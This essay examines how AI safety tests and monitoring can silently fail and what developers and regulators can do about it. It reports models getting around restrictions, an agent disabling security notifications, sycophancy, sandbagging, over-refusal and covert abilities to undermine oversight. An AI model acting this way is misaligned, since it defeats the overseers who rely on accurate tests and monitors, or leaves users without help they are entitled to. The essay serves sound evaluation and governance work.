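One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and its code deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question. A grader who saw only one of these messages would have had little reason to object.

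This method is weaker when users are satisfied. People liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example. If a model steers someone towards a pension with a hidden exit fee, they may be grateful until the fee falls due, long after the conversation has ended. Developers therefore also need reports from outside the conversation, such as complaints, refund requests and security logs.

Monitoring can reveal behaviour that few testers would think to test. In a case Infobae describes, a user inside OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took the instruction too literally, as covering security notifications, and disabled them. This removed one way for staff to notice a problem. If a monitor sent a routine signal every few minutes, staff could notice such a loss because the signal would stop.

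Monitoring may be getting less reliable. Monitors usually read both what an agent does and the reasoning it writes, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Deployment simulation also depends on the model's written reasoning, because OpenAI's graders use it to recognise some kinds of deception.

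A developer can turn a known incident into a test, as OpenAI did after pausing the long-running model that had got around its restrictions. OpenAI reports that when models improved on tests derived from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. The blogger thezvi welcomes the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but does not accept monitoring and catching each attempt as a lasting solution. A model that will get around its restrictions to finish a task may find ways that no past incident covers, and become better at them.

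Developers can check how far this criticism applies by building tests and training the model using only incidents from before a certain date, then seeing whether the tests would have caught the later ones. If the tests catch only repeats of the earlier incidents, they will probably miss the next new kind of failure too.

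## What should developers and regulators do when a test's validity is in doubt?

Suppose a test finds no dangerous hacking ability in a new model, and the testers then learn that the model recognised the test. The result may still be correct. The developer has to decide whether to release the model anyway, and regulators have to decide what they can require of a developer in that position.

### Three ways to treat a doubtful pass

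The developer can treat the pass as genuine, treat it as a warning, or disregard it and rely on what it knew before. The best choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, B the benefit lost by holding back a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or p < B / (B + H)

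In the invented example from the start, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing and 1.2% after passing a test that worked. If that test had flagged it, the chance would have been 67%.

| H compared with B | Release if p is below | Pass treated as genuine (1.2%) | Pass disregarded (10%) | Pass treated as a warning (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | Release | Release | Hold |
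| 20 times | 4.8% | Release | Hold | Hold |
| 100 times | 1.0% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

If the test was uninformative, 10% is the right figure. When the harm is 20 times the benefit, a developer who treats the pass as genuine will release a model that should have been held. When the harm is only five times the benefit, a developer who treats the pass as a warning will hold back a model worth releasing.

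Testers are seldom sure that a test has stopped working. Suppose it either still catches 90% of dangerous models or has become uninformative, and that releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The developer should then release only if it is at least 61% confident that the test still works. This assumes that the test is no more likely to have stopped working if the model is dangerous, which may be wrong. The 10% starting estimate that the model is dangerous came from experience with earlier models, and a new ability that defeats the test may also make the model more dangerous. A developer that disregards the pass should therefore reconsider that estimate too.

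In May 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, in effect disregarded doubtful evidence when it assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company might not announce such automation, and neither kind of evidence was available to Anthropic when it released the model.

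### Declaring what a result covers

Aircraft regulators have long limited each approval to what its evidence supports. They approve an aircraft for a specified range of speeds, weights and other conditions, and a pilot may not legally fly it outside that range. A manufacturer that changes the design extensively has to apply for a new certificate.

The first Ariane 5 rocket shows why good results need such limits. It reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so one value became too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Ariane 4's record was sound evidence that the software worked, but only on Ariane 4's flight path.

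A developer could attach a similar declaration to each test result, listing the model version, tools, memory, computing budget and number of copies it covers. The result would lapse if any of these fell outside what was listed. Anthropic has tried a version of this for whole assessments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a "specified scope of applicability".

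An expiry date is also useful because it covers changes that nobody thought to list, such as a new method of attack. Anthropic's current safety policy calls for an overall risk report every three to six months, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Six months is long enough for the length of task that the best models can complete to more than triple, if it doubles every 3.6 months. When Anthropic had a much more capable model in April 2026, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview between its regular February and August reports.

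*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends evaluating systems throughout their life. Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive, so a developer could choose tests based on the assumption the change affects. A developer that gives a chatbot long-term memory should repeat the tests that began with an empty memory. If it lets a model work unattended for a week, it needs tests of long tasks, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

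A safety margin allows for growth between tests and for measurement error. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, the developer tests every three months, and its testers may be underestimating task length by a third. If task length grows 1.8-fold between tests, the developer should act when the measured length reaches about 15 hours.

The developer also has to notice when a model enters the margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, because models should cross an early threshold while the risk is still low. But it is worrying that the developer and a reviewer with extensive access could disagree about whether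 the models had crossed it. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Staged release and independent evidence

A developer in doubt can also release a model to a few users first. This provides evidence that tests cannot and limits the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints an account by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of how the company did this with its Mythos-class models. The company had the models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for defensive security work until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in the meantime.

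A first stage without serious incidents is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Like a simulation, it can miss rare behaviour. After a million uses with no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence. Trusted partners are also unlikely to attempt the misuse that most worries the developer, so a trial with them reveals more about the model's own misbehaviour than about what criminals could do with it.

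Several lines of evidence help most when they can't all fail for the same reason. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic considered each route to catastrophe and stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals and values, and the company's ability to detect dangerous behaviour. It found strong reassurance against harms that would take a long, reliable and undetected effort, and less against harms from a single action.

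Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, 4% of dangerous models pass both, but that rises to about 11% if half of each check's misses come from one ability that defeats both. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance unit, but it ran the same software as the main unit and failed for the same reason.

### Safety cases and live indicators

A safety case breaks its main claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, into smaller claims. It gives evidence for each and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. It should also list possible defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument if true. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on a doubtful test.

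A written safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing, just as the tests behind it can. Self-driving car engineers address this by attaching measurements called safety performance indicators to the safety argument and continuing to collect them while the cars are in use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes doing the same for advanced AI models, so that a change in an indicator prompts a review of the claims that depend on it.

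The fragment below starts from a claim in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supported the claim partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The indicator and the action in the fragment are invented.

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot undermine its alignment assessment |
| Assumption | It is too unreliable on long, complex tasks to hide a fault throughout an audit |
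| Indicator | Testers tell the model to hide a harmless habit from auditors, and count its successes in 20 audits |
| Action if the model succeeds even once | Stop relying on the assessment, pause any wider release, and justify further use from other evidence |

This indicator has an 88% chance of tripping if the model can hide the habit 10% of the time, and still an 18% chance if it can do so only 1% of the time. The developer should choose the threshold, and what it will do if the indicator trips, before seeing the results, because it will have a strong incentive to explain away inconvenient results.

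The indicator could also fail silently, because a model that is underperforming on purpose might let the auditors find the habit. Testers could reduce this risk by first training a copy of the model to hide the habit well. In AISI's sandbagging game, a little training on correct answers restored the performance of underperforming models.

Indicators are also useful after release. A developer could send known harmful requests through its live safeguards every week and record how many they stop. According to the August 2026 blog post, Anthropic had recently disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers. As a result, the company raised its assessment of one chemical and biological risk for the past period. Weekly checks might have exposed the gap much sooner if the planted requests went through the affected part of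 the system.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the fullest public examples of such an argument. The first of the eight main claims in its part on misaligned models is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being caught. Several later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed serious misalignment as evidence that there is none, and that inference is sound only if the models could not have hidden such misalignment.

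Anthropic says the argument could be wrong if the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, if important abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if evaluation awareness is more common than it has measured. METR (2026) had already given evaluation awareness as its main disagreement in its March review of the *Sabotage Risk Report*, because such awareness could weaken the alignment assessment.

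Kumari reports that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, but also intends to keep arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, including one based on monitoring models while people use them. This is sensible, but the two lines of evidence are not fully independent because, as Anthropic acknowledges, models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would make it easier for them to exploit gaps in it.

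There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on monitoring. Anthropic corrected its April update on Mythos Preview three days after publication to make clear that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists among the August disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. AISI found that monitoring is also getting harder, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the decline in monitorability was faster than they had anticipated.

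Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

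This agreement is less reassuring about future models than about the ones reviewed. If the risk is low because a model can't do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model appears. Confidence in the detection methods could have carried over to that model, at least partly, but METR lacked that confidence. A developer that relies on limited capabilities to show that risk is low therefore needs a way to tell when they are no longer limited, and saturated tests are poorly suited to this.

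### What current rules require

Of the main rules in force, the European Union's come closest to the practices described above. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They must also set safety margins that allow for poor elicitation and later gains in capability.

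They also have to report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". They must update the report if they have good reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined. Such reasons can include new tools, more computing time, and developments that weaken the tests' external validity (how well their results apply outside the test). This amounts to a declared operating range. Its main weakness is that the developer writes the list of conditions, which covers only foreseeable ones and so may leave out the new ability that matters.

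California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic capabilities and to risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law sets no standard for test validity. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer misled by a silent failure would often qualify. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, which may expose a failed test after the event.

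Federal testing in the United States is voluntary under a June 2026 executive order, according to the OECD post. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research. In a letter to the British prime minister, AISI's leaders noted that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits.

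Developers' own frameworks cover parts of the problem. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a change in deployment makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". Google DeepMind uses early warning thresholds. Anthropic's policy relies on regular risk reports, and the company says it will work towards regular outside review of them. thezvi reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time and that does little to bind the company. Nathan Calvin objects that the policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei, answering Calvin, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a test becomes outdated, but it also lets a developer disregard a warning indicator that has been triggered.

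### The case against heavier duties

Strict rules for doubtful results would delay some safe and useful models. Amodei believes that Anthropic gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos-class models. If only the most careful developers accept such delays, less careful ones may gain customers and influence.

False alarms also cause problems. Anthropic wants its biological safeguards to miss almost nothing, and Amodei acknowledges that they therefore block a significant amount of legitimate work. Caution can also harm people directly. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question related to suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to support a person in crisis.

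False alarms become more frequent as indicators are added. If a safety case has ten indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, at least one will go off falsely in about 40% of quarters. Withdrawing the model every time would be unworkable, and staff would probably start raising the alarm thresholds. It is more realistic to respond in stages. The first alarm could require an investigation within a fixed time and stop any expansion of access. The developer would then withdraw the model only if the investigation confirmed the alarm or could not explain it.

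More testing also creates some danger, because testers sometimes switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. After incidents in its evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. Requiring a retest after every small change would lead to many more such tests.

Regulators could also make silent failure worse by writing particular tests into law. A developer could then meet its legal duty by passing a test that no longer worked, and would have less reason to look for a better one. The OECD post argues for standardised evaluations because they would lower costs and make it easier for companies to operate across borders. The EU code partly avoids the problem of outdated tests by asking for state-of-the-art methods suited to the model and the risk, but regulators then have the difficult job of judging whether a developer's choice was good enough.
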